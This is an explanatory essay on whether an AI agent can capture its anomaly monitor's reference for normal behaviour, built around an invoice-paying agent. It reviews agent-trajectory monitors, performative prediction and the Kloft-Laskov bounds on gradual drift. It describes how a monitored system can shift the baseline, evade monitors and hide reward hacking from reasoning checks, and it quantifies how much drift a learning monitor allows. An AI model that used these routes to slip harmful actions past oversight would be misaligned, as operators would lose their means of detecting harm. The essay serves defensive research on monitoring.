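# Whether a monitor's notion of normal behavior can be captured by the system it monitors

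## How a monitor decides what is normal

An AI agent is a language model with access to tools. It can read mail, query a database, edit files or move money, and it chooses each step based on the result of the last one. Nobody can read everything a busy agent does, so organizations often add a monitor, which is a program, a second model or a person that examines the agent's actions and can raise an alarm or block them. The agent is then the monitored system.

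A reference-based monitor compares actions with a reference, meaning the data, model or judgment that defines what is normal, and raises an alarm when they depart too far from it. Some other monitors instead check actions against a list of known harms. Reference-based monitors predate AI agents. In the 1990s, the research institute SRI built NIDES, an intrusion detector that kept a profile of each computer user's habits and flagged large deviations from it. An AI agent, however, may influence the reference used to monitor it. Its past actions fill the logs, its messages fill the context that a second model reads, and it may share much of its training with the model that evaluates it. If it can shift the reference, harmful actions may start to count as normal.

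A company might let an agent pay its invoices. The agent reads each invoice, matches it with a purchase order, looks up the supplier's bank account and sends the money. The harmful action is a payment to an account that someone changed without verification. For example, new bank details arrive for a known supplier, nobody phones the supplier to confirm them, and the agent sends the money to a stranger. The monitor has to catch this payment whether an outsider has fooled the agent or the agent is pursuing a goal its owner would reject.

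A monitor that relies on a list of known harms would need the list to include this fraud and every other one. A reference-based monitor needs only examples of ordinary payments, which is most of its appeal. In *Skynet*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach for agents in general because labeled examples of misbehavior are scarce, differ between deployments, and have the same blind spots as the threat catalog they came from. A monitor that has learned only from harmless work can, in principle, flag a kind of attack that nobody has seen before.

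### Surprisal, thresholds and false alarms

Suppose the reference gives every possible action *a* a probability P(a). The surprisal of the action is

s(a) = −log₂ P(a)

and its unit is the bit. An action with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and every further halving of the probability adds another bit. If one payment in 1,000 in the company's records went to a recently changed account, the next such payment has a surprisal of log₂ 1000, or about 10 bits. A monitor with its threshold at 8 bits raises an alarm on any action less probable than 1/256, so it flags this payment. A payment to the account on file, with a probability of 0.9, comes to about 0.15 bits and passes.

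Lowering the threshold can catch more fraud, but it also causes more false alarms. The false alarm rate is the share of harmless actions that the monitor flags, and it has to be very small because nearly all actions are harmless. At a payment firm whose agents take a million actions a day, a rate of 0.1% means staff have to read about 1,000 false alarms a day. If ten of the million actions are fraudulent payments and the monitor flags all ten, about one alarm in a hundred is real. Staff who have already dismissed hundreds of false alarms may well dismiss a real one too.

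The threshold in bits doesn't determine the false alarm rate by itself, because companies do many things that are each rare. Suppose 5% of the agent's harmless work consists of 500 odd jobs, all equally common. Each has a probability of 1/10,000 and a surprisal of about 13 bits, so a monitor with an 8-bit threshold flags all of them, and its false alarm rate is at least 5%. Designers therefore often score a set of harmless runs and set the threshold so that only, say, 1% of the scores exceed it. This gives the intended rate on those runs, but the rate may change by next month if the company has taken on forty new suppliers. False alarm rates can also be far higher than 1%. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, cites an earlier detector for agent logs with a rate of 66.7%.

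### Four kinds of reference

In a survey of 90 studies of agent logs, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents*, distinguish detectors that learn their criteria from earlier runs, detectors that test for fixed patterns such as an agent repeating itself in a loop, and detectors that ask a language model to judge behavior in context. For the question of who can influence a reference, a slightly different division is more useful:

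- A frozen record. The monitor learns from last year's invoices and then stops learning. Nothing the agent does today can alter the record, but the record goes stale as the business changes.
- A record that keeps updating. NIDES was of this kind. Such a monitor gets used to new suppliers by itself, and equally to whatever else the agent has lately been doing.
- A model's prediction given the context. A language model reads the conversation and documents so far and gives a probability for the next action. Payment to a new account is improbable in general, and much less so right after a message that announces new bank details.
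- A model judge's opinion. A second model reads the agent's run and answers whether it looks acceptable. There may be no explicit probability anywhere, and the reference is whatever sense of the ordinary the judge has from its own training and instructions.

More context can help a monitor detect faults. *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses* (2026) computes the surprisal of the text that a tool returns to an agent, averaged over its length, under two contexts. A faulty response may look normal under the narrower context and improbable only when the context includes the user's statements and the earlier tool responses. For example, a bank account number may look ordinary until it is compared with last month's invoice, which lists a different number.

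### Unusual and harmful are different things

All four references answer some version of the question whether an action is ordinary. The company wants to know whether it is harmful. The two come apart, as the invoice agent shows:

| | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| **Usual** | The agent pays the monthly cleaning bill to the account on file. | The agent pays a changed, unverified account at a company where suppliers switch accounts every week and nobody checks. |
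| **Unusual** | The agent pays a new foreign supplier for the first time, after a clerk has confirmed the account by phone. | The agent pays a changed, unverified account for a supplier that had kept the same account for ten years. |

A reference-based monitor checks whether an action fits its reference for normal behavior. This helps detect harm to the extent that harmful actions are mostly abnormal and harmless ones are mostly normal.

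Studies have measured both false alarms on harmless runs that look like attacks and missed attacks that look like ordinary work. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, tested a simple detector on harmless runs that superficially resemble an attack, such as an agent dealing with a genuine security warning. It flagged 38.7% of them, compared with 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs. Its training data included labeled attacks, so it is not a purely reference-based monitor. The Skynet detector of Zhang and colleagues, which learned from harmless runs alone, missed more attacks of the kinds that most resemble ordinary work.

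Sometimes the text of an action does not show whether the action is normal. *DriftNet* (Pinjari and Saint-Germain, 2026) gives a banking example in which an agent looks up loan fees, encounters a planted instruction in the result, and adds an outside address as a beneficiary. Adding a beneficiary is routine, but this addition is wrong because the address belongs to nobody the user knows. A monitor can detect that only if it has the list of known contacts.

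A language model can find the correct answer highly predictable on average and still produce a wrong one. Perplexity, a standard measure of how well a model predicts a text, is the exponential of the average surprisal per token (a word or a piece of one). *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (Veličković, Barbero and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about copying strings of zeros and ones that applies to a broad class of transformers, the design behind most language models. If such a model copies every opening stretch of some infinite string correctly and with certainty, there must be other strings that it copies wrongly, even though its average surprisal at the correct answer approaches zero as the strings get longer. The paper's test case compares a row of zeros with the same row with a one at the end. On long rows, the model tends to keep writing zeros with confidence, and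 the one wrong digit has almost no effect on the average.

So a text can be highly predictable and still be wrong. The theorem concerns copying and extends to payment logs only by analogy, but the arithmetic of averages applies to them directly. Suppose that in a run of 200 actions, 199 have a surprisal of 1 bit each and the fraudulent payment has a surprisal of 10 bits. The mean is 1.045 bits, so a monitor that scores whole runs by their mean can hardly detect the payment, while one that scores each action would flag it.

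### Monitors for agent trajectories

Much of the work of 2026 deals with trajectories, the step-by-step logs of what an agent did. Skynet is the clearest reference-based monitor among them, and its reference is a frozen record. It turns each run into a graph, with steps as nodes and with edges for order, delegation and the flow of data. Two neural networks convert the graph into a vector z, one working from what the steps do and the other from how they connect. Training pulls each harmless run toward harmless variants of itself and pushes it away from copies that break one regularity, for instance a copy in which a step takes its data from an unexpected source. Skynet then sorts the training runs, 4,494 of them, into 150 clusters with centers c₁ to c₁₅₀, and scores a new run G by its squared distance to the nearest center:

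S(G) = minₖ ‖z(G) − cₖ‖²

When Zhang and colleagues replaced the 150 centers with a single one, the share of anomalous runs that Skynet caught fell by about a third, which suggests that harmless agent work has no single typical form. They set the threshold from the scores of the training runs, aiming for a false alarm rate below 1%, and got 0.89% on harmless runs held back for testing. With that threshold, Skynet caught all 311 anomalous runs in two test sets and 82.7% of the 497 in a third, broader one.

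Those numbers are good, but Zhang and colleagues assume a representative collection of harmless runs and an adversary who can't tamper with the measurements or the detector. Abbasi and colleagues also point out that the harmless and anomalous runs come from different sources, so some of the distance that Skynet measures could come from differences between the datasets.

DriftNet learns from labeled attacks as well as from harmless runs, so it gives up the main advantage of a reference-based monitor. In return, it can identify which step brought in the attack and which later steps served it. It reads the text of each step along with four features, some of which indicate whether the agent's action points to an address outside the user's known contacts. On its test set, it flagged 98.5% of hijacked runs, 1.5% of ordinary harmless runs, 2.9% of suspicious-looking harmless runs, and none of the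 218 runs in which the agent had met an attack and resisted it.

*TrajAD* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for wrong tool calls, pointless loops and continuing after the task is finished, rather than for attacks. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned a four-billion-parameter model on more than 60,000 normal and faulty runs, and it found 82% of the faults. General models that were only prompted found between 28% and 70%, which Liu and colleagues attribute to a tendency to assume that an agent's actions are valid. None of those models had more than eight billion parameters, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well today's large models would judge.

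How would such monitors do outside the laboratory? Abbasi and colleagues looked at eleven published evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test runs. Real attacks are presumably much rarer. In October 2026 they reported what happens when the share drops. Their detectors learned from AgentDrift, the same synthetic benchmark that DriftNet uses, and kept thresholds chosen without any test data. One of them had an AUROC of 0.879, which means that a randomly chosen hijacked run scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one 87.9% of the time. That sounds usable. But the share of alarms that are real, the precision, depends on how common attacks are:

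precision = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

If 2% of runs are under attack (π = 0.02) and the detector flags 77.1% of attacks (TPR = 0.771) and 19.2% of harmless runs (FPR = 0.192), precision is 0.076, or about twelve false alarms for every attack flagged. At an attack share of 0.1%, precision falls to 0.004. Precision also depends on the kind of harmless run. At the 2% attack share, it was 0.117 when all the harmless runs were ordinary and 0.039 when all of them looked suspicious.

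New tools caused a separate failure. Abbasi and colleagues hid a growing share of the tool names at test time, as if the agent had moved to unfamiliar software. The AUROC of their best detector of tool-call sequences fell from 0.936 to 0.674, and its false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. A cruder detector that ignored tool names stayed at an AUROC of 0.830, and became the better of the two when roughly half the tools were new. The main cause was that the best detector had a slot for "unknown tool" that was never used in training. Hiding some tool names during training largely fixed the problem. For the invoice agent, such a failure means that a change of banking software could by itself fill the alarm queue with false alarms.

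Detectors did even worse when moved to another benchmark. None of those trained on AgentDrift beat chance on AgentDojo, a collection of recorded agent runs, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52. A reimplementation of DriftNet's design fell from 0.998 on its home benchmark to 0.481. Surface features explain much of the gap. For example, five fixed phrases occur in 99.6% of the hijacked AgentDojo runs and in none of the harmless ones, so a detector can score almost perfectly there without learning anything about how a hijacked agent behaves.

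The only monitor that carried over was AlignmentCheck, a model judge released by Meta. It asks a language model whether the agent's latest action pursues a goal that the user did not set. It had no training on either benchmark and reached an AUROC of 0.930 on AgentDojo with an open Llama model as the judge. At a 2% attack share, however, most of its alarms were still false (precision 0.096). With Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge, precision rose to 0.320 on AgentDojo but was only 0.054 on AgentDrift. Abbasi and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to the detector, and only one of the eleven evaluations they audited did so.

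## What it means for a system to capture its monitor's reference

Suppose the invoice agent, without being told to, starts asking every supplier to re-enter its bank details once a quarter. Nearly all the new details are genuine. Payments to recently changed accounts rise from one in 1,000 to one in 100. The monitor keeps updating its record, so the surprisal it assigns to such a payment falls from about 10 bits to 6.6, below the threshold, which is still 8 bits. When one of the new account numbers belongs to a stranger, the payment passes, although the monitor would have flagged it last year.

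This is capture: a change in the reference, caused by the monitored system, after which harmful actions count as normal. An exact definition needs two histories. Let h be the actual history that the monitor has learned from or reads as context. Let h₀ be the history that would have come about if the agent had kept to the way of working its operators approved, with everything outside its influence unchanged. Write s(a | h) for the surprisal of action *a* under the reference built from h, and τ(h) for the alarm threshold. The agent has captured the reference with respect to a harmful action *a* if

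s(a | h₀) > τ(h₀) and s(a | h) ≤ τ(h)

Capture means that the monitor would have flagged an action but doesn't because of what the agent did earlier. For a model judge that gives no probabilities, the two conditions become "would have flagged" and "passes".

Some monitors recompute their alarm threshold as they run, so the threshold depends on past data. *The Price of Self-Calibration* (2026) analyzes monitors that do this to keep the share of alarms at a chosen level. They hold that level even under adversarial shifts in the data, but a fault that resembles harmless drift can go undetected while the alarm rate stays on target, so a steady alarm rate of 1% is no evidence against capture.

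Nobody can observe h₀, but an operator can approximate it in two ways. The first is to keep a copy of an older reference and score today's actions against both that copy and the current reference. This method overstates capture because the older copy lacks every legitimate change in the business since it was made. The second is to rebuild the reference without the agent's own contributions, which may leave very little data if the agent makes all the payments.

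The definition doesn't require intent, and it can be met before anyone has taken the harmful action. The person who eventually benefits may be an outsider who has never heard of the monitor.

### Evasion, tampering and legitimate change

| | What changes | Verdict under h₀ | Verdict under h |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Capture** | The reference, because of the system's behavior | Flags the harmful action | Passes it |
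| **Evasion** | The appearance of the harmful action | Passes it | Passes it |
| **Tampering** | The monitor's code, settings or sensor data | Flags it, given true data | Unreliable |
| **Legitimate change** | The reference, through outside events or with approval | Passes the new, harmless behavior | Passes it |

A system that evades its monitor does not change the monitor's reference. The experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect AI systems that have escaped human control, favored anomaly detection as the most practical method, but one of them raised a worry about evasion, warning that a sufficiently advanced AI could blend into normal behavior.

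In a measured example from Google, Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* a training run in which a penalty for reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what it asks) accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Open talk of hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, while the share of hacks the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, adds that signs of hacking in the solutions rose by 26%. If that figure tracks the number of hacks, silent hacks roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, talk of hacking stayed about constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and was not used for any production model.

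A search of the model's reasoning for talk of hacking would have shown a large improvement by the end of the run. This is evasion, because training changed how the model appeared but left the search unchanged. The model didn't need to intend this, since the penalty alone favored reasoning that didn't mention hacking.

Tampering means changing the monitor's code or settings without authorization, or falsifying the data that reach it. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for keeping certified systems compliant as they change, treats this as a separate problem and calls for redundant monitoring components that verify one another, plus anomaly detection on the monitoring data. Those defenses could all work perfectly during a capture, because the log is accurate, the code is intact, and the update rule does what its designers wanted. The threat table in Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), *LLM-enabled Applications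 Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*, makes a similar distinction, listing telemetry tampering under data poisoning and feedback loops under model drift.

Some cases are close to the border between capture and tampering. If the agent writes "supplier confirmed by phone" in its memory file when nobody phoned, the note is false, but the file accurately records what the agent wrote and the monitor reads it as designed. Under the definition above, this is capture if the note makes the monitor accept the payment. Altering the phone company's call log, however, would be tampering.

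Legitimate change is the hardest of the three to separate from capture, because surprisal alone can't distinguish them. Some designs therefore add a judgment about harm or authority. *MCPShield* (2026), a security layer for agents that call outside tools, instructs its judging model not to treat change alone as malicious and to reserve high drift scores for behavior that conflicts with a tool's description or has risky side effects. *ARC-2* relies on authority instead. When the environment has drifted beyond a set limit, people review whether the old baseline is still adequate or the system needs recertification.

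### Attacks on learning and attacks on a finished detector

Computer security had a version of this distinction long before language-model agents. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, sort attacks on learning systems along three axes:

- **Influence.** A causative attack affects the training data. An exploratory attack exploits weaknesses of a detector without affecting its training.
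- **Security violation.** An integrity attack gets harmful items accepted. An availability attack disrupts normal operation, usually by getting harmless items blocked.
- **Specificity.** A targeted attack concerns one particular item, and an indiscriminate attack a broad class of them.

The running example is a spam filter. In an exploratory integrity attack, a spammer rewords a message until the existing filter no longer recognizes it as spam. In a causative attack, the filter retrains on incoming mail, and the spammer's earlier, harmless-looking messages teach it to accept the later ones.

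Barreno and colleagues model exploratory and causative attacks as games. In the exploratory game, the defender chooses a learning procedure H, which produces a detector f = H(X) from training data X supplied by a fixed source. The attacker then chooses only the data that f classifies. In the causative game, the attacker also influences the source of X, so f depends on the attacker. Evasion belongs to the exploratory game, and capture belongs mostly to the causative game.

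The taxonomy fits capture imperfectly. It assumes an attacker with aims and costs, while capture may involve no attacker. It also ties causative attacks to training, but text in a language model's context can change what the model expects without any training. Under a strict reading, this would be an exploratory attack. For a reference-based monitor, however, what matters is whether the standard it applies to the action has changed, and text in its context can change that standard.

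### Predictions that change what they predict

A reference is a kind of prediction, and the monitor uses it to decide which actions to block or pass. Those decisions shape the record that the monitor later learns from. *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) surveys the theory of such loops. A prediction is performative if it influences what it predicts. When a video service predicts that a visitor will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes a click more likely. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, drivers take that road and fill it.

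In the formal version, a model has parameters θ, and a distribution map D(θ) gives the data that result from deploying it. A model θ* is performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that its own deployment produces:

θ* minimizes Risk(θ, D(θ*)) over all θ

Retraining on those data returns θ* again. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data give no reason to change the model, even though a better one may exist. They also show that repeated retraining converges to a single stable point if, roughly, the data respond only weakly to changes in the model and the model's loss is well-behaved.

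A monitor with a threshold can violate the first condition, since a tiny change in the reference may turn a block into a pass. Suppose 2% of all payments would go to changed accounts if none were blocked. Staff review the blocked payments and release only those they can confirm, which make up about 0.1% of all payments. A monitor whose reference starts at 0.1% assigns payments to changed accounts about 10 bits and blocks them. They then make up 0.1% of next month's record, so the reference doesn't change. A monitor whose reference starts at 2% assigns them 5.6 bits and passes them all, so they make up 2% of its record. Both references are stable and accurate, but only the first keeps the unconfirmed payments from going out.

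*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves the much more general result that one can always efficiently find predictions that shape outcomes and still pass strict tests of validity. Such predictions are not always desirable, however. A monitor can therefore forecast the agent's log accurately and still be captured.

In performative prediction, the reference affects behavior, whereas capture is the reverse. An agent could capture a reference without ever responding to it. When both effects are present, they can sustain each other.

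### The argument for capture in five premises

The case that capture could let a harmful action through has five premises, and it fails if any one of them does:

1. The reference depends on data or context.
2. The monitored system influences that data or context.
3. Some history that the system can reach makes a harmful action score as normal.
4. The system reaches such a history, by intent or because training selects for it.
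5. No other check catches the action.

An operator can freeze the monitor's reference. In *From Admission to Invariants*, Fernandez (2026) proposes a monitor that fixes its reference on the day the agent receives authorization. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) reports that current agent frameworks don't maintain behavioral baselines across sessions, so many operators may have no long-run record for an agent to capture.

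Freezing the reference can make detection worse, though, by an amount that seems to vary. *Where Does Detection Fail?* (2026) compares reference policies for detectors in industrial control systems. One detector, GeCo, became much worse at separating attacks from normal operation when its reference updated. Another, FuSAG-Net, had an AUC of 0.848 with a fixed reference, 0.709 with an hourly update, and 0.920 with a guarded update. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) counts adaptive baselines among several promising approaches for agents. A model judge with frozen weights still reads a new context every time, so its reference may still change. An operator can check whether an agent's behavior shifts a monitor's reference by scoring the same harmful test actions every week while keeping them out of the record. If the scores never change, whatever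 the agent does, its behavior does not shift that monitor's reference.

An agent may have little influence over the reference data because it is only one contributor among many. If the reference pools payments from 500 companies, one agent's habits hardly affect it, provided the other contributors are independent. But if all 500 companies run the same model, that model's habits enter the pool 500 times.

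Small shares can matter too. Barreno and colleagues cite a result by Kearns and Li about learning from labeled examples when an adversary has full control over a fraction β of them. In general, the adversary can prevent the learner from getting its error rate down to ε if

β ≥ ε / (1 + ε)

For an error rate of 1%, that is just under 1% of the data. This is a worst case, and an agent that pays invoices chooses from a much narrower set of actions than the adversary in the theorem, but it may have produced close to 100% of the company's payment log. In *Deceptive Alignment Monitoring*, Carranza, Pai and colleagues (2023) raised the related concern that models increasingly generate and select training data, and knew of no method for checking whether such data served a hidden goal. The relevant evidence is who produced each part of the reference and how much the scores change when the operator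 leaves out the agent's part.

To make an action normal, the agent might first have to do abnormal things, which the monitor would flag. How much protection this gives depends on what the monitor measures. If a harmful payment has a visible feature that no harmless payment shares, such as a destination under sanctions, the agent can make that feature common only by making payments that openly display it. The bank-details example is different because the fraudulent payment looks just like the harmless ones that became common.

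*ConfGuard* (2026), a monitor for agents that schedule machine maintenance, supports the objection. It limits how far each accepted step can move a prediction. In one setting, an attacker who shapes the monitor's history therefore needs at least 3.4 time windows to push a healthy machine into a false alarm, and the drift leaves a visible one-way trend. *From Noise to Signal* (2026) gives evidence for the premise: statistical baselining like that in widely used security tools may lose sensitivity when anomalous behavior persists, because the baseline comes to include it. Limits on the speed of drift would bear most directly on this premise, as would sandbox tests that look for the lowest score a given harmful action can reach.

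Selection can lead a system to shift its monitor's reference even if the system has no plan to do so. This matters because a skeptic can fairly object that an invoice agent gains nothing from shifting the reference, and that an agent which starts each session without memory can hardly plan over months. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test in which a learner predicts two random quantities, and the best prediction for each is zero. But a prediction above 0.5 for one of them makes the other less variable, and so easier to predict, in the next round. Ordinary training produced learners that passed the test by ignoring this opportunity. When an outer loop repeatedly replaced the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best, using the same measure of performance, learners often failed the test by giving up current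 accuracy to make later predictions easier.

Rotating learners through separate copies of the environment suppressed the effect in these small tests but did not work well in a simulated news recommender. These experiments are far from a payment agent, but a company that keeps whichever version of its agent causes the fewest alarms is running a similar outer loop. A more direct experiment would train one copy of an agent under a monitor that learns from it and another under a frozen monitor. If only the first copy took up habits that widened the reference, selection would be the likely reason.

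The premise that no other check exists is probably the weakest one for large payments, because a phone call to the supplier exposes the fraud no matter how the payment scores. The interviews in *Signals in the Noise* also suggest that human-curated signatures of known threats have historically worked better in cybersecurity than automated anomaly flags, and such signatures don't shift with an agent's habits. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, found that reading a model's reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring its actions and outputs alone.

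However, checks can fail together. Google's training run shows that the wrong kind of training can make written reasoning less informative. Rules that look at one action at a time can't constrain the proportions of different actions. In Fernandez's simulation, the share of low-risk tools in an agent's calls fell from 72% to 26% without the agent breaking a rule, although the demonstration is weakened by the fact that the rules forbade only tools the agent did not have. An agent's monitoring of itself can't replace an outside check either. In *The Boiling Frog Threshold* (2026), some agents that watched their own prediction errors under gradual drift failed before any internal alarm went off. An operator can measure how much the other checks catch by switching off the reference-based monitor in a rehearsal and counting how many planted harmful actions are still stopped.

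### Hard cases

A system can capture its monitor's reference through habit, without intending to. The invoice agent has no goal beyond finishing its work. It phones suppliers about changed accounts, but few of them answer, and it gradually stops calling. Clerks clear the resulting alarms because the payments turn out fine, and the monitor learns to treat payments without a call as normal. Unintended drift can still tend toward harm, because skipping a safety check usually saves time and ordinary pressure for speed encourages it.

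*The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) describes a similar case that falls outside the definition. An adaptive classifier replaces parts of itself when its errors rise, and an external monitor adds up those errors to detect changes in the data. With a high alarm threshold, the monitor detected the change in fewer than 1% of runs, because the classifier adapted before enough errors accumulated. A low threshold caught the larger changes but produced far too many false alarms once the data contained noise. The classifier has no intent but still deprives the monitor of its signal. However, the monitor's standard stays the same, and the classifier's owner may want it to repair itself this quickly.

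Suppose the agent adopts a better procedure that looks abnormal at first, confirming accounts through the bank's own verification service instead of by phone. The monitor raises alarms, staff find nothing wrong, and the reference adapts. Krueger and colleagues stress that a system changing its own data isn't bad in itself, since a good collision warning makes collisions rarer. Whether this case is capture depends on what the monitor has learned. If either a phone call or a bank confirmation now counts as normal, the reference has only added a harmless practice. But if the monitor records phone calls and not bank confirmations, payments without a call now count as normal, and a payment with no verification of any kind will pass. In that case the agent has captured the reference, even though it behaved well and improved its work.

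Under the definition, a change that operators knowingly approve is not capture. Suppose the finance department decides that payments under $500 no longer need verification, and accepts that some fraud will get through. The approved way of working has changed, so h₀ changes with it, even if the decision is a bad one. But a clerk who clears one alarm has approved one payment, not a new standard for all later ones. And if the agent drafted the proposal and left out that three suppliers had already lost money to fraud, the department's approval rests on what the agent chose to report. A reasonable test is whether the department would have agreed had it known what the agent knew.

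A monitor can pass a harmful action without having been captured if that action was always common. If a company's suppliers switch accounts every week and nobody checks, a fraudulent payment looks normal under both the original reference h₀ and the current reference h, so restoring the older one would not help. The case is different if the monitor's first record came from a pilot month in which the agent was supposed to phone suppliers and didn't. A comparison of before and after would find no change, because no earlier reference exists. But an unverified payment would have looked unusual against a record of the approved procedure, and by that standard the agent captured the reference before the monitor had flagged any payments.

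## Gradual drift when the reference keeps learning

If a monitor keeps learning from recent behavior, a series of small changes, each accepted as normal, can move its reference without raising an alarm. Security researchers studied this gradual drift well before AI agents existed, and for one simple detector they worked out how far the reference can move and how much data that takes.

Kloft and Laskov (2012), in *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, analyzed a detector that represents what the monitor records about each event as a list of numbers, called a point. The detector keeps a running average of past points, called the center, and flags any new point that lies further from the center than a fixed distance, the radius. It adds a new point to the average only if it has accepted that point.

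Suppose the invoice agent's monitor tracks a single number, the amount of each invoice from one cleaning firm. The average is $1,000 and the radius is $200, so the monitor accepts invoices between $800 and $1,200. A padded invoice for $1,800 raises an alarm, and would pass only if the average had first risen to $1,600, a shift of three radii.

Kloft and Laskov call this shift the relative displacement. Let c₀ be the original center, cᵢ the center after *i* more points, r the radius, and u an arrow of length 1 that points from c₀ toward the harmful point. Then

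Dᵢ = (cᵢ − c₀) · u / r

In the formula, displacement includes only the center's movement toward the harmful point, measured in units of the radius r. A harmful point at distance d from the original center passes once the displacement reaches d/r − 1. For the $1,800 invoice, d/r is 4, so the required displacement is three radii.

### Full memory and fixed windows

If the monitor keeps everything it has ever accepted, each new point counts for a little less than the one before. Say it starts with n points. The k-th new point is then one of n + k, and it lies at most one radius from the current center, so it can move the center by at most 1/(n + k) of a radius. Adding up these steps gives

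Dᵢ ≤ 1/(n + 1) + 1/(n + 2) + … + 1/(n + i) ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

A displacement of D radii therefore takes at least n(eᴰ − 1) points, a minimum that grows exponentially with D. With n = 1,000 and a displacement of three radii, the minimum is about 19,086 invoices.

But Kloft and Laskov point out that keeping all the data largely defeats the purpose of a detector that adapts. Suppose instead that the monitor has a fixed window, so that the average always carries the weight of n points. Each accepted point can then move the center by 1/n of a radius, no matter how long the monitor has been running. In the worst case

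Dᵢ = i/n

and three radii take only 3,000 invoices. Kloft and Laskov proved this for a rule that removes one average point's worth of weight at each step. Dropping a random old point gives the same result in expectation, and dropping the oldest one doesn't help either. One might hope to do better by dropping the old point most similar to the new one, since that preserves variety. In their simulations, however, the center still moved at a steady rate, and when each point consisted of many measurements it moved faster than under the simple rule.

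A longer memory slows drift, but it helps much less over short distances. For a shift of three radii, full memory multiplies the required data by more than six. For a shift of 0.18 radii, it raises the requirement only from 180 points to 197, because the logarithm is almost a straight line near zero. Full memory therefore gives little extra protection against harmful actions that already look nearly normal.

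A longer memory also slows the monitor's adaptation to harmless change, since the same limits apply. If the cleaning firm's prices gradually rise to $1,600, a monitor with full memory has to accept at least 19,086 invoices before its average catches up, and will probably flag many genuine invoices before then. Widening a fixed window from 1,000 points to 10,000 makes both harmful drift and honest adaptation ten times slower. If the firm raises its price from $1,000 to $1,300 overnight, the monitor rejects every new invoice, however long its memory, and can't learn the new price until someone resets it by hand.

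A long memory also retains bad data. *Adaptive Intrusion Detection System using Transformer-Based Neural Networks and Continual Learning Approach* (2026) discusses detectors that store a sample of old data and use it in every update. Any corrupted data in that store affects every later version of the detector, whereas a window that drops its oldest points eventually discards such data.

### How other people's data limits the drift

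The calculations so far let the adversary supply every new point. If some of the new points come from elsewhere, they pull the average back. Let ν (the Greek letter nu) be the adversary's share of the new data. On average, a new point then pushes the center outward by up to ν/n radii. The harmless points still cluster around the original center, so they pull it back by (1 − ν)D/n, and this pull grows as the center moves away. The two forces balance when D = ν/(1 − ν). Kloft and Laskov's exact result for the expected displacement is

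E(Dᵢ) = [1 − (1 − (1 − ν)/n)ⁱ] · ν/(1 − ν) ≤ ν/(1 − ν)

With a 5% share, the cap is 0.053 radii. In the invoice example, padded invoices could raise the average by at most about $10.50, no matter how many arrived. This guarantee is much stronger than the exponential one because it holds however long the attack continues.

The cap depends heavily on the share, however:

| Adversary's share of new data | Cap on expected displacement | New points needed for three radii (n = 1,000) |
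|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.053 radii | never reaches it |
| 50% | 1 radius | never reaches it |
| 75% | 3 radii | comes ever closer |
| 90% | 9 radii | about 4,050 |
| 99% | 99 radii | about 3,080 |
| 100% | none | 3,000 |

As ν approaches 1, the cap disappears and the fixed-window result i/n applies again. This limit describes a monitor that learns only from the system it watches. For this purpose, an agent that makes 99% of a company's payments is hardly different from one that makes all of them.

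An operator could respond by limiting how much any one source contributes to the reference. To hold the agent to 5%, the monitor may learn from only one of the agent's payments for every 19 made by someone else. If clerks make only ten of every thousand payments, the monitor must discard nearly all of its data. The clerks' payments may also be unrepresentative, perhaps because clerks handle only the difficult cases. A reference built mostly on their work would flag much of the agent's ordinary work. It would also contain few examples of any new kind of task the agent legitimately took on.

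### Halting updates when false alarms rise

There is a gap in the calculation above. As the center moves, the monitor may start rejecting harmless points on the far side, and rejected points no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov therefore add a limit α on the false alarm rate. If the rate exceeds α, the monitor returns to a saved safe state, and the operator can switch off learning. The cap on the expected displacement becomes

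E(Dᵢ) ≤ [ν + α(1 − ν)] / [(1 − ν)(1 − α)]

For a 5% share and a 1% limit, this comes to 0.063 radii instead of 0.053, so most of the protection remains.

False alarms also rise when harmless behavior changes. A company that takes on forty new suppliers could exceed the limit within a week, and the monitor would stop learning when it most needs updating. Kloft and Laskov warn that a limit set too low would stop updates almost permanently, while one set too high would let an attack through. They suggest collecting new data for a period such as 24 hours and updating only once there is enough to estimate the false alarm rate.

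The method also needs harmless data that the monitored system didn't produce. In the invoice example, a monitor whose average has drifted to $1,600 accepts only invoices between $1,400 and $1,800. It would flag every genuine invoice for $1,000, and these false alarms would reveal the drift. But if all the invoices are now close to $1,600, there are no false alarms to reveal it.

A stored sample of old, harmless invoices solves that problem. Kloft and Laskov assume that harmless data lie symmetrically around the original center. Under this assumption, once the center has moved by more than one radius, the monitor rejects at least half of any representative stored sample, even if the monitored system supplies all the new data. Large shifts are therefore easy to notice, but smaller ones may not be, and in practice a small shift can be enough for the monitor to accept harmful data.

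### The test on web traffic

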